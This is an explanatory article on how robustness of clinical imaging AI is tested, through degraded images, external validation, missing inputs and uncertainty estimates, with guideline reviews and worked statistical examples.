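# Stress tests, uncertainty estimates and missing-data tests as evidence that clinical imaging AI is robust

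## What it means for an imaging model to be robust

Medical imaging AI takes an X-ray, a CT or MRI scan, a mammogram or a tissue slide and gives clinicians a score for the presence of disease, an outline of a tumour, or sometimes a draft report. Developers build it by fitting a model to thousands of past images with known answers, but performance often drops when the model is used with other machines and other patients. Robustness is how well performance holds under a specified change in the model's inputs or setting. Developers look for evidence of robustness by degrading images on purpose, testing the model on images from other scanners and hospitals, withholding inputs the model was designed to use, and checking whether its uncertainty estimates (numbers meant to be higher when the output is more likely to be wrong) identify the errors.

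### From the X-ray machine to the decision

A chest X-ray classifier can perform much worse at a hospital with different equipment. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications*, trained one to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, using 5,763 images from a single digital system at the National Lung Hospital in Vietnam. They measured its performance by AUC, which is how well the scores rank abnormal images above normal ones; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The plain version of the classifier reached an AUC of 0.966 on 1,278 held-out images from that system, but 0.658 on 356 images from an Indonesian hospital that used computed radiography, in which a plate stores the exposure and a separate reader digitises it.

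Many steps in producing a chest radiograph could cause problems for a model. The generator's voltage affects contrast. A mobile unit has less power than a fixed one, so its images are noisier, and scattered radiation softens the edges. Digital detectors usually give a better image than computed radiography at the same dose. The beam may cross the chest from back to front or from front to back. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, list projection, portable units, detectors, image processing, case mix and local reporting habits among the things that can differ between hospitals.

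The manufacturer's software then processes the raw signal, and an update can change every image from one day to the next. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues simulated an update that sharpened mammograms, and the balance between missed cancers and false alarms shifted immediately (*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, 2023). Researchers can't always find out afterwards how an image was processed. PadChest, a public chest X-ray collection, records the scanner's manufacturer but not the processing algorithm (*Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, 2026).

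The developer then prepares the image for the network. Shin and colleagues, for example, cropped each image to the lungs and resized it to 512 by 512 pixels. The network produces a score from the prepared image, and a finding counts as positive if its score reaches the operating threshold, which is 0.50 in hChestXR, the commercial product that Basar and colleagues tested. Scores can also change when the vendor replaces the model. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, a newer version of a product for tuberculosis screening gave a higher median score, which lowers specificity if a clinic keeps the old threshold. Finally, a clinician reads the result and decides whether to act on it.

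### Distribution shift and where to look for it

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) sorts shifts by what changes. In its notation, X is the image, Y is the label and Z is the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly. P(Y) is how often each label occurs, and P(X given Z) describes how a given anatomy appears in an image.

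| Kind of shift | What differs | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | How the image records the anatomy | P(X given Z) | Another scanner, protocol or software version |
| Population | The patients themselves | P(Z) | Older patients, other diets or ethnicities |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | P(Y) | A screening clinic instead of a referral hospital |
| Annotation | How people label the same image | P(Y given X) | Another grading scale, less experienced readers |
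| Manifestation | How the disease shows in the body | P(Z given Y) | Patients who arrive at a later stage |

Real moves between hospitals mix these shifts. The Vietnamese patients had symptoms and had come to a specialist hospital, where 79% of the test images were abnormal. The Indonesian patients had come for check-ups, and 23% of their 356 images were abnormal. Population and prevalence therefore shifted along with the machine, and any of the three could explain the fall in AUC to 0.658. Two other results suggest the machine was the cause. The plain classifier reached 0.898 to 0.937 at three other Indonesian hospitals whose patients had also come for check-ups, and when Shin and colleagues retrained it with different image processing, its AUC on the same 356 images rose to 0.944. Annotation shift is unlikely because one radiologist labelled the images from both countries.

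Developers can also create a shift by cleaning their data. Castro and colleagues note that removing noisy scans before training has an effect resembling an acquisition shift once the model is used on noisy scans in the clinic. Cleaning test data also limits what the results cover. Basar and colleagues excluded 68 patients whose X-ray or CT was incomplete or technically inadequate, which is normal, but their results don't extend to such images.

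Different kinds of shift need different remedies. If a model starts flagging more patients, the hospital may be admitting sicker people or may have bought a new detector, and the model's scores can look much the same in either case. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that adjusting the outputs often fixes a prevalence shift but may drastically worsen the model's probabilities if the cause is a change in the images.

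An in-distribution test uses held-out cases from the same source as the training data, so it estimates performance on similar cases. Even that estimate becomes too optimistic if developers repeatedly use the same test set while adjusting the model. External validation uses data from a hospital or other source that contributed nothing to training. These data usually differ from the training data in several real ways at once, and studies tend to report the combined effect as one number. In a stress test, the tester deliberately changes the inputs, for instance by adding blur in fixed steps, and measures how far performance falls. The tester knows exactly what changed, but the change may not closely resemble anything a scanner produces.

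### The metrics

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it leaves unflagged. Lowering the operating threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), Basar and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% in 940 patients. Only 21 of those patients had a visible pneumothorax, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was wide, from 71% to 97%.

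The chance that a flagged patient has the disease, called the positive predictive value, depends on prevalence as well as on these two numbers. At a prevalence of 2.2%, 22 of every 1,000 X-rays come from patients with the disease. At the rates just given, the model flags about 20 of these patients and about 20 healthy ones, so about half of its flags are false. At a prevalence of 20%, about 92% of its flags would be correct.

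AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models but means it can mislead when used to judge robustness. If every score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, while the calls at a fixed threshold may change a great deal. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this in their mammography experiments. They set a threshold on one manufacturer's scanner so that sensitivity equalled specificity, then applied it to another manufacturer's scanner. The AUC was maintained, but Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.295. They then realigned the new scanner's scores to the old distribution, which requires no diagnoses, and the index rose to 0.651. Because realignment doesn't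 change the order of the cases, all of that gain came from where the threshold fell.

The same drift occurs in prostate MRI. In *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system*, thresholds chosen to give at least 90% sensitivity in one data set gave sensitivities from 74% to 97% across the data sets. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) therefore recommends evaluating models at operating points that the investigators fix beforehand.

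AUC also depends on who the patients are. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) grouped patients by a text-based estimate of how likely a finding was before the X-ray. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, the AUC was 0.848 in the quarter of patients least likely to have it and 0.725 in the quarter most likely to. A model could therefore have a lower AUC at a hospital that mostly X-rays patients already suspected of having the condition, even if the scanner is the same.

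Segmentation models draw outlines, and the usual score for those is the Dice overlap. If A is the set of pixels the model marks and B the set an expert marks, then

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical outlines). If the expert marks 100 pixels, the model marks 80 and 60 of them coincide, Dice is 120/180, or 0.67. Large structures dominate the score. A model that outlines a 1,000-pixel tumour perfectly and misses a separate 10-pixel one entirely still gets 0.995.

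### Equal scores at home, different behaviour elsewhere

Models that score equally well on in-distribution data can perform differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They compare it to a system with more unknowns than equations, which many solutions can satisfy. Which model training returns depends on an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets the network's starting weights. One run might produce a classifier that relies on lung texture, and another a classifier that relies partly on a brightness pattern that happens to accompany disease at that hospital. Both would be right equally often on test cases from that hospital, but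 the second could do worse on images from another scanner, where the brightness pattern may be absent.

In a more familiar failure, the training data themselves are misleading. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The ink predicts the label in such data, so any model that fits the data as well as possible will use it, and retraining on the same data won't help. Underspecification is a different problem, in which two models trained the same way can perform differently on new data. D'Amour and colleagues found it in medical imaging and other fields.

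Shin and colleagues trained five versions of their classifier. The AUCs were nearly identical on their own data, from 0.962 to 0.970, but ranged from 0.544 to 0.944 on the 356 Indonesian images. The versions differ in image processing rather than random seed, so this isn't a pure case of underspecification, but anyone choosing a model faces the same problem. On their own data, the version using histogram equalisation, a standard contrast adjustment, scored 0.962, and the one using unsharp masking, a standard sharpening filter, scored 0.965. A developer choosing between these two by those figures would pick unsharp masking, which scored 0.544 on the Indonesian images, while histogram equalisation scored 0.917.

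A robustness result therefore applies only to one trained model. If the developer retrains it, they have to repeat the stress tests, even if the code, data and test score are unchanged.

### The five parts of a robustness claim

People use the word for quite different things (Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, found eight concepts of it), so a claim that anyone can check has to name the model, the change, the range of that change, the metric and the tolerated loss. In symbols, for a metric M where higher is better, a model f, a reference condition c₀ and a range C of changed conditions:

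$$M(f, c_0) - M(f, c) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C$$

where δ is the tolerated loss. The words "for every" matter. Across the six other X-ray systems in the study by Shin and colleagues, the plain classifier lost about 0.10 of AUC on average and 0.31 on the worst system. A claim about the average needs to say so.

In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) ask developers to write down in advance what degrades the data and which performance metric they want to protect. Their sample specification for software that drafts MRI reports includes scans from the top four vendors and common imaging artefacts. It doesn't state how much performance loss is acceptable, so the software can't fail the test until someone adds a limit.

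Now take the best of the five classifiers, which Shin and colleagues trained with simulated changes in contrast, sharpness and noise, and consider two sentences about it:

- On each of the six other X-ray systems in the study, the classifier's AUC is no more than 0.03 below its 0.970 at home.
- With added noise up to the strongest level in the study, the classifier's AUC is no more than 0.03 below its 0.970 at home.

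The first sentence is true, since the lowest of the six AUCs is 0.944. The second is false because the AUC is 0.801 at the strongest noise level. Shin and colleagues set no tolerance, and the 0.03 is only for illustration. "The model is robust" could mean either sentence, so a reader cannot check it. The range matters just as much, because the first sentence would also be false if it covered the large public collection CheXpert, where the AUC is 0.832.

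### Accuracy, calibration and benefit

Robustness is about how much performance a model loses when conditions change, so a model can be robust without being accurate. A classifier with an AUC of 0.60 at every hospital is perfectly robust to a change of hospital but of very little use in any of them. A robustness criterion therefore needs a minimum acceptable performance as well as a maximum tolerated loss.

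A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases it rates at 80% are positive. A model can lose calibration even when its sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same. Suppose a model is well calibrated at the Vietnamese prevalence of 79% and gives an image a probability of 80%. The image has barely changed the odds, from about 3.8 to 1 to 4 to 1. In a hospital with 23% prevalence, if normal and abnormal X-rays each look as they did before, Bayes' rule gives the same image a probability of about 24%. The model will still show 80%, and a doctor who relies on that figure will badly overestimate the risk.

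Clinical benefit is a separate question because it depends on what people do with the output. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) estimates cancer detection rates from past screening images and calls them hypothetical, because a retrospective study can't simulate how radiologists respond to the AI or what a consensus conference would decide. Detection rates in the screening programme also differed between devices when radiologists read without AI, for reasons the investigators could not clearly explain, so a difference between devices is not necessarily caused by the model.

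## Which robustness tests are standard

Testing on data from other hospitals and scanners is the closest thing to a standard robustness test for medical imaging AI. Guidelines strongly recommend it, and manufacturers often cite it as evidence to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, but most published imaging studies don't include it. Tests with degraded images, missing inputs or uncertainty estimates are less established.

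People may call a test standard because guidelines recommend it, because studies commonly report it, or because everyone who runs it follows the same protocol, with the same conditions, measurements and pass mark. The four kinds of test compare as follows:

| Test | Do guidelines recommend it? | Do studies commonly report it? | Is there an agreed protocol? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded images | Yes, as one way to evaluate robustness | Often in research on robustness, rarely elsewhere | No |
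| Other scanners and hospitals | Yes, strongly | Often in FDA summaries, but in a minority of imaging studies | Only the rule that the data must be new to the model |
| Missing inputs | They recommend a detector for missing values, but no test of performance without them | Rarely for images | No |
| Uncertainty estimates | They recommend calibrated estimates, especially for tools in clinical use | Unclear, because the main surveys don't count it | No, several measures compete |

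### What FUTURE-AI recommends

FUTURE-AI is a set of guidelines for trustworthy medical AI. Its name is an acronym of its principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. The first version, *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues, 2021), covered only imaging and came out of five European research projects. It gives 55 recommendations, each with questions for a checklist, and nine of them concern robustness.

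| Recommendation (2021) | What developers should do | Does it test the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Image harmonisation | Make images from different centres more alike | No |
| Feature harmonisation | Check that measurements taken from the images are repeatable | No, it tests the measurements |
| Observer variability | Measure how disagreement between annotators affects the algorithm | Yes |
| Quality control | Detect artefacts and abnormal images | No |
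| Phantoms | Scan the same test object at several centres to calibrate the machines | No |
| Data augmentation | Train on images with simulated noise, blur and artefacts | No |
| Heterogeneous data | Train and evaluate on several centres, vendors and protocols | Yes |
| Uncertainty estimation | Report an uncertainty beyond the classifier's own score | No, it asks only for the estimate |
| Equity in accessibility | Optimise and test the tool on images from low-resource settings | Yes |

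Noise and blur appear here only as ways to augment the training data, so a developer could meet this item without measuring how the finished model performs on a noisy image. One of the explainability items does call for adding noise during testing, but to check whether the model's explanations stay the same, not its diagnoses. Missing data come up under traceability, where the checklist item is whether the developer has quantified the missing values in the data set, not what the model does when a scan is absent.

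The second version covers all healthcare AI. Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023), in *FUTURE-AI*, reduced the list to 30 recommendations, and the BMJ published the guideline as *FUTURE-AI* (2025), with the backing of 117 experts from 50 countries. It has three recommendations on robustness, and the experts rated all of them "highly recommended" for research prototypes as well as for tools that will go into clinical use:

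- At the design stage, list the sources of variation that the tool will meet. Examples include differences between scanners, imaging protocols and operators, motion artefacts, and the lower image quality in busy emergency units.
- Train on data that represent those variations.
- Evaluate robustness under conditions that reflect clinical practice, and if the results are poor, try a remedy and test that too.

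For the evaluation, Lekadir and colleagues suggest testing with real variation, such as pairs of scans of the same patient or data from several vendors, and simulated variation, such as added noise, artefacts and blur. They also suggest varying the technicians or annotators. Degraded images have moved from a training technique in 2021 to a recognised form of test. However, such images are only one example of how to follow the recommendation, and a developer can also follow it by using multi-vendor data without degrading any images.

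External validation comes under universality and has the top rating for both research and clinical tools. The test data must be separate from the training data, and any clinical evaluation should take place at several sites unless the tool is intended for a single centre. The guideline also recommends checking performance at each hospital that adopts the tool, but this is highly recommended only for tools in clinical use. The experts had disagreed over whether to ask for multi-centre or local evaluation, and the final guideline includes both.

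Both are worth having. In the study by Shin and colleagues, the plain classifier did far worse at one Indonesian hospital than at three others. If the developers had tested it only at those three, they would have had a respectable multi-site result, and the fourth hospital would have found the problem only by running its own test.

Missing inputs and uncertainty estimates both come under quality control, which the experts recommended for research and highly recommended for clinical use. Lekadir and colleagues suggest a detector that flags missing values or images unlike the training data. This can warn a radiologist that an MRI sequence is absent, but it can't show how accurate the model is without that sequence. They also want calibrated uncertainty estimates for each patient or data point. This implies a test, because a developer has to compare stated probabilities with actual outcomes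 to claim calibration. But the recommendation doesn't require anyone to check whether the cases marked uncertain are the ones the model gets wrong.

The guideline also recommends periodic audits after deployment, for example once a year, partly to detect changes in the incoming data. A hospital that changes its scanners or their software would have reason to repeat the tests sooner.

### Checklists for reporting and appraisal

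FUTURE-AI sets out what developers should do, while the better-known checklists cover what authors report or how reviewers judge a finished study. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* makes this distinction explicitly and places FUTURE-AI outside the reporting guidelines. The descriptions of each checklist's scope below are based on *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, except for PROBAST+AI, which neither paper covers.

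| Document | Kind of study | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM (2024 update) | AI in medical imaging | Reporting where the data came from, how the authors defined the correct answers, and how they evaluated the model |
| TRIPOD+AI | Models that predict a diagnosis or outcome | Reporting data sources, participants, predictors and performance |
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy | Reporting the accuracy study |
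| PROBAST+AI | Prediction models | Judging the risk of bias in a study |

The difference matters when a paper cites one of these documents as a sign of quality. A team that trains and tests a tumour classifier at one hospital, runs no stress test, and describes all of this accurately may have fully met a reporting guideline, because the guideline's aim is complete reporting. Lekadir and colleagues argue that CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI don't offer best practices for building and deploying AI tools. Complete reporting does make a missing test easier for readers to spot.

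That gain depends on authors following the checklist. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* advises them to state their adherence and include a completed checklist, since naming a guideline doesn't show that they followed it. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a review that found 26 guidelines for AI in health research, published between 2009 and 2023, but describes adherence as inconsistent.

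### What regulators require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness once the Act's high-risk duties take effect. Most imaging AI will probably count as high-risk, and Lekadir and colleagues treat all healthcare AI as high-risk under the Act. Makers of high-risk systems must put them through a conformity assessment, a formal check that they meet the rules.

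The Act requires robustness but doesn't establish which tests would prove it. For example, it doesn't specify how much blur a mammography model should tolerate, or at how many hospitals a developer should test it. Xian and colleagues similarly find that the Act addresses both natural changes in data and deliberate attacks, but in too little detail to guide testing in a specialised field.

The US FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers. The public summaries of cleared devices are more informative about what evidence has been enough in practice. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) examined these summaries and found that manufacturers most commonly supported robustness and universality with retrospective tests on independent data sets, evaluations at several sites, analyses of patient subgroups, and checks of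 hardware compatibility.

That list of common evidence doesn't include adding noise, withholding inputs or checking uncertainty estimates. A public summary is much shorter than the application behind it, though, and may leave out such tests even if the manufacturer ran them. A hospital considering a product would have to ask the manufacturer whether it did.

### How often researchers report each test

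The broadest count comes from Balendran and colleagues, who reviewed research on robustness across healthcare. Their search returned 8,585 records, and 274 met their criteria. The eight concepts of robustness that they found were:

- changes to the input, such as noise or blur
- missing data
- errors in the training labels
- imbalanced data, where one outcome is much rarer than another
- the choice and reliability of the features a model uses
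- the choice of model and how developers train it
- external data and shifts between settings
- adversarial attacks, which are small changes that someone designs to fool the model

Three of these correspond to tests covered here: changes to the input, external data and missing data. Uncertainty estimation isn't among the eight, so the review can't show how common it is.

Changes to the input were the most frequent concept, at 142 of 526, or 27%. The 526 are combinations of specialty, data type, model type and concept, so a paper that tested three types of model with added noise would count three times. The review set out to map how researchers use the idea of robustness. Its count therefore leaves out studies that ignored robustness, and the 27% is not the share of all medical AI studies that run a noise test.

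Just under half of the review's 526 combinations concern imaging, with 167 for images and 84 for measurements derived from images. Close to half of the 167 image combinations concerned problems that none of the four tests addresses, namely label errors (23%) and adversarial attacks (22%).

Missing data made up 20% of the combinations that used clinical data, such as records and laboratory values, probably because gaps are a familiar problem in clinical records. Balendran and colleagues mention only one study that considered the loss of an entire modality, or type of input, so someone planning to test an MRI model without one of its sequences has few examples to copy from this literature.

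Xian and colleagues counted something else. They looked at over 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, and recorded the evidence of robustness for each. The percentages match a total of 51 models, which gives these approximate numbers:

| Evidence of robustness | Share of models | Implied number out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
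| None | 31.4% | 16 |
| Consistent performance across several data sets | 33.3% | 17 |
| Data from external sites | 9.8% | 5 |
| Data with a known shift | 5.9% | 3 |
| Synthetic data | 3.9% | 2 |

Consistent performance across data sets is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems because, as Xian and colleagues point out, the relationship between the data sets is generally unknown. A model might do equally well on four public X-ray collections because it works on images from different equipment, or because all four came from similar machines. Tests at external sites or on shifted data would be more informative, but few of the models had them.

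These figures don't transfer directly to imaging products either. The sample includes text-only language models, and it covers what developers published about research models rather than what companies submitted for devices. With only 51 models, the percentages for the smallest categories are also very uncertain. One more model with a synthetic-data test would have raised the share with such a test from 3.9% to 5.9%.

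Reviews limited to imaging give a more direct but less encouraging answer. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that none of the included studies reported how the model performed with added noise, at a different resolution or on data from a different source. It recommends making robustness testing a minimum requirement for clinically oriented studies. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* reports that fewer than 20% of AI imaging studies include external validation. That figure comes from earlier work and is best treated as a rough indication, but even on a generous reading, most studies lack external validation.

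A high count wouldn't settle the matter, because it depends on what reviewers decide qualifies. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (2026) scores studies against the FUTURE-AI principles and marks a principle as "reported" if the study describes at least one relevant design choice, evaluation or implementation detail. By that rule, a study that used augmentation in training could get credit for robustness without testing it. The rule suits this review, which only maps what studies mention and doesn't claim to judge their quality. But readers who see that a percentage of studies "reported robustness" need to check whether those studies measured it.

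### Why there is no common protocol

Part of the explanation is how the experts wrote FUTURE-AI. The consortium surveyed its members about each of the 55 recommendations in an early draft and dropped those that drew the most criticism, particularly those that prescribed specific methods. That was a reasonable choice for a guideline that has to work for genomics and mobile health as well as radiology, and it helped keep disagreement below 5% on every recommendation in the final vote. But it also left the guideline without a specified noise level, number of hospitals or acceptable loss of performance.

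Two developers can therefore follow the same recommendation and produce results that nobody can compare. One might blur 200 mammograms slightly and report the average AUC, while the other might test on three vendors' machines and report the lowest sensitivity.

The experts also considered asking for third-party clinical evaluations, but decided that these would be impractical at scale, especially where resources are limited. A developer can therefore follow the guideline with tests that it designed, ran and scored itself. Many of the experts saw adversarial attacks, unlike other changes to the input, as a cybersecurity issue, and the guideline covers defences against them under data protection.

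External validation has no fixed form, except that the test data must stay out of training. Lekadir and colleagues give three sites in one country or five sites in two countries as examples, not minimums. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) call for robustness assessment alongside external validation, to better estimate how a model will perform across healthcare settings. This makes sense, because a handful of hospitals may not include the old scanner or poor image that causes trouble later.

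Researchers can evaluate uncertainty estimates with several measures, but these assess different properties, so reporting only one leaves the others untested. *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* compares some of them. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, after sorting predictions into bins by confidence. It changes with the number of bins, so two teams can get different values from the same predictions. Spearman correlation measures whether uncertainty tends to rise as the segmentation gets worse. It depends only on the ranking, so a model can score well even when its probabilities are far too high.

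Current tests of any kind rarely cover some situations that matter in the clinic. Xian and colleagues suggest giving a model a chest X-ray and asking it to diagnose a knee injury, to see whether it recognises that it lacks the necessary information. They find that robustness evaluations have not yet included realistic cases of the uncertainty that doctors often face. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* similarly considers an imaging system's ability to detect unfamiliar images and safely decline to answer more important than most published metrics.

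A single protocol for all of medical imaging may not be achievable, or even desirable. Motion, for example, matters much more for an MRI scan, which takes minutes, than for an X-ray, which takes a fraction of a second. Xian and colleagues would instead standardise tests task by task, with a written specification for each task. Until a field agrees on a specification, developers have to choose and justify their own test conditions and pass mark.

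## Setting the test conditions, the pass mark and the sample size

Developers who choose their own test conditions and pass mark should write both down before they run the test. Otherwise they can easily, even without meaning to, choose conditions the model handles well and set the allowed drop in performance just above the drop they observed. The plan also has to specify the model version, the operating threshold, the metric, the patient groups to report separately and the number of cases. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 asks manufacturers how they set their thresholds and which version they tested, partly so that the agency can tell whether they adjusted the model after seeing the test data. The guidance is still a draft, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the agency aims to finalise it within 12 months.

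### An inventory of the site

The conditions most worth testing are those that occur at the hospital where the model will be used, so planning starts with an inventory of them. Hospitals store most medical images as DICOM files, and a script can read the technical fields in a year's worth of file headers. A person has to check the items that the headers don't record.

| What to count | Where to find it | What it decides |
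|---|---|---|
| Scanner makers, models and software versions | Image headers | Which machines the test images should come from |
| Settings such as slice thickness, tube voltage or MRI field strength | Image headers | The range of settings to test |
| Motion, noise, metal and other artefacts | A random sample that someone inspects | Which degradations to simulate |
| Studies that lack an expected sequence or view | Each study compared with its protocol | Which inputs to withhold |
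| Age, sex, ward and reason for the scan | Headers and referral records | Which patient groups to report separately |

Headers may leave out the processing software, as in PadChest, and they don't record that a patient moved. The random sample should include the technically poor scans that researchers often exclude. The sample needn't be huge. If 15 of 300 scans show motion, the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%, which is precise enough to decide that motion belongs in the test.

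A product for many hospitals needs an inventory from several of them. The FDA's draft states that a single site is generally not enough to show that data represent the intended patients, and gives three geographically diverse US sites as an example of what may be enough. The developer can then compare the inventory with a description of the training data, if that description is specific. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (2025) treats calling training data "large or diverse" without further detail as a sign of hype, and expects a list of institutions, scanners, dates and exclusion criteria. A scanner that is common at the hospital but absent from the training data should be among the first things tested.

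### The robustness specification

Xian and colleagues use the term "robustness specification" for a list of the scenarios to test for a given task, along with the degradation mechanism and the metric to protect. Their example for software that drafts MRI reports includes changes in contrast, cropping and resolution, as well as the vendors and artefacts mentioned earlier. It also covers how people use the software: conversations of up to 15 turns, comparisons of up to five images, typing errors, and requests unrelated to MRI.

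The first column below comes from this example, and the rest is one way a tester might add the missing metrics and limits.

| Scenario | Degradation mechanism | Metric to protect | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four scanner vendors | Different hardware and reconstruction alter contrast and texture | Sensitivity for tumours at each vendor | No more than 5 points lost at any vendor |
| Common artefacts | The patient moves during the scan | Sensitivity for tumours | No more than 5 points lost |
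| Lower resolution | Thick slices blend small lesions into the tissue around them | Sensitivity for lesions under 10 mm | No more than 5 points lost |
| Non-MRI images | Someone attaches the wrong file | Share of these images that the software refuses | At least 99% |

Xian and colleagues allow the software to refuse an image if its quality is too low. That is sensible in a clinic, but the tester has to specify in the plan how refusals count. Suppose a model finds 180 of 200 cancers on clean images. On blurred versions, it refuses 20 of the 200 cancer images and finds the cancer in 162 of the other 180. Its sensitivity stays at 90% if the tester leaves out the refusals, but falls to 81% if they count as missed cancers. Testers can avoid hiding this drop by reporting both figures and setting a limit on refusals.

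### Tests that use a mathematical distance

Much of the research on robustness defines the permitted changes by distance instead. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the test covers every x′ for which

$$\|x' - x\| \le \gamma$$

where γ is the largest distance allowed. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), for example, mainly uses a maximum change of 4/255 per pixel. On an image with grey levels from 0 to 255, no pixel may become more than 4 levels lighter or darker. An algorithm then searches within that limit for the alteration that does the most damage.

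Such a test is precise and anyone can repeat it, but distance is a poor guide to what happens in a hospital. If a new detector makes every pixel 10 levels brighter, the image falls outside the limit and the test excludes it, although a radiologist might barely notice the difference. The test also includes patterns of tiny changes, calculated pixel by pixel, that no scanner is likely to produce. Xian and colleagues likewise object that nothing guarantees the test images are realistic, though they note that the two approaches overlap, since faint scanner noise, for instance, could satisfy both. A distance limit makes most sense when the concern is deliberate tampering.

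### The metric, the tolerated loss and the patient groups

The metric should reflect the harm a failure could cause. If the danger is a missed cancer, the pass mark should limit how far sensitivity can fall at the operating threshold the clinic will use. Specificity needs its own limit, because if a degradation raised every score, the model would detect more cancers but also send many more healthy people for further tests.

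Clinical trials call the tolerated loss a noninferiority margin. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* defines it as the largest difference that is clinically acceptable, and says that investigators should justify it in advance. Imaging and endoscopy studies often choose 5 or 10 percentage points, with reasons of varying quality:

- *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* set 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity.
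- *Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* allowed 10 points of sensitivity, on the grounds that a larger loss would be unacceptable.
- *Study of Bladder Cancer Detection in Standard White Light Versus AI-Supported Endoscopy-02* took 5 points from the confidence interval of a meta-analysis, which put the sensitivity of ordinary endoscopy at 71%, plus or minus 5.

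The bladder study's margin is based on how precisely researchers know the sensitivity of the older method, which has little to do with how many missed tumours are acceptable. It is more useful to convert the margin into patients. In a service that sees 400 cancers a year, a 5-point loss of sensitivity means 20 more missed cancers if it affects every scan, and one more if it affects one scan in twenty. Clinicians can debate whether those numbers are acceptable, and the inventory shows what share of scans is affected.

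The plan should also name the patient groups. The FDA warns in its draft that a good overall result can hide a poor one in a smaller group. Developers who choose the groups after seeing the results can nearly always find a set with reassuring results.

### Average and worst-case results

Suppose motion blur affects 5% of a hospital's scans and lowers the model's sensitivity on those scans by 20 points, and nothing else lowers it. The average loss across all patients is 1 point, well within a limit of 5, but the loss for patients with blurred scans is four times the limit.

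Both figures are correct. If the tester weights each condition by how often it occurs, the average estimates how many extra cancers the service will miss. The worst-case figure shows whether there is a condition in which nobody should rely on the model. The worst-case figure matters here because the 5% of patients who move may not be a random sample. They are more likely to be in pain, very young or confused.

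An unweighted average can hide a poor result on one test. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) averages five stress tests into a single robustness score from 0 to 1. A model that scores 1.0 on four tests and 0.2 on the fifth gets 0.84, the same as a model that scores 0.84 on all five. The score is useful for ranking models, but a hospital needs the five separate results.

"Worst case" can also mean the most damaging alteration that an algorithm can find within a distance bound. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that such alterations may not represent real medical use, and instead estimate how often a model is right when the alteration is random. A standard network classified 90.7% of clean bowel-tissue images correctly, but scored 77% on this measure with altered colour saturation, 66% with defocus and 40% with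 motion blur. Even an average over random alterations therefore has to be broken down by type, because the overall figure would obscure the low score for motion blur.

### A paired comparison

When testers degrade images themselves, they can run the model on both the clean and perturbed versions of each case. Suppose the model finds 180 of 200 cancers on the clean images. On the perturbed images, it misses 14 of those 180 but finds 4 that it had missed before. The net loss is 10 cancers in 200, or 5 percentage points of sensitivity.

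The uncertainty comes from the cases that changed. With b cancers lost, c gained and n in total, Erdoğan and Orekıcı Temel (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the simplest 95% interval for the net loss, known as the Wald interval, as

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here the square root is √17.5, or 4.18, and the interval is 5 ± 4.1 points, from 0.9 to 9.1. If the pass mark is "no more than 5 points lost", the whole interval has to lie below 5, so the model doesn't meet it. The true loss could still be below 5 points, perhaps as small as 1, and a larger test might show that.

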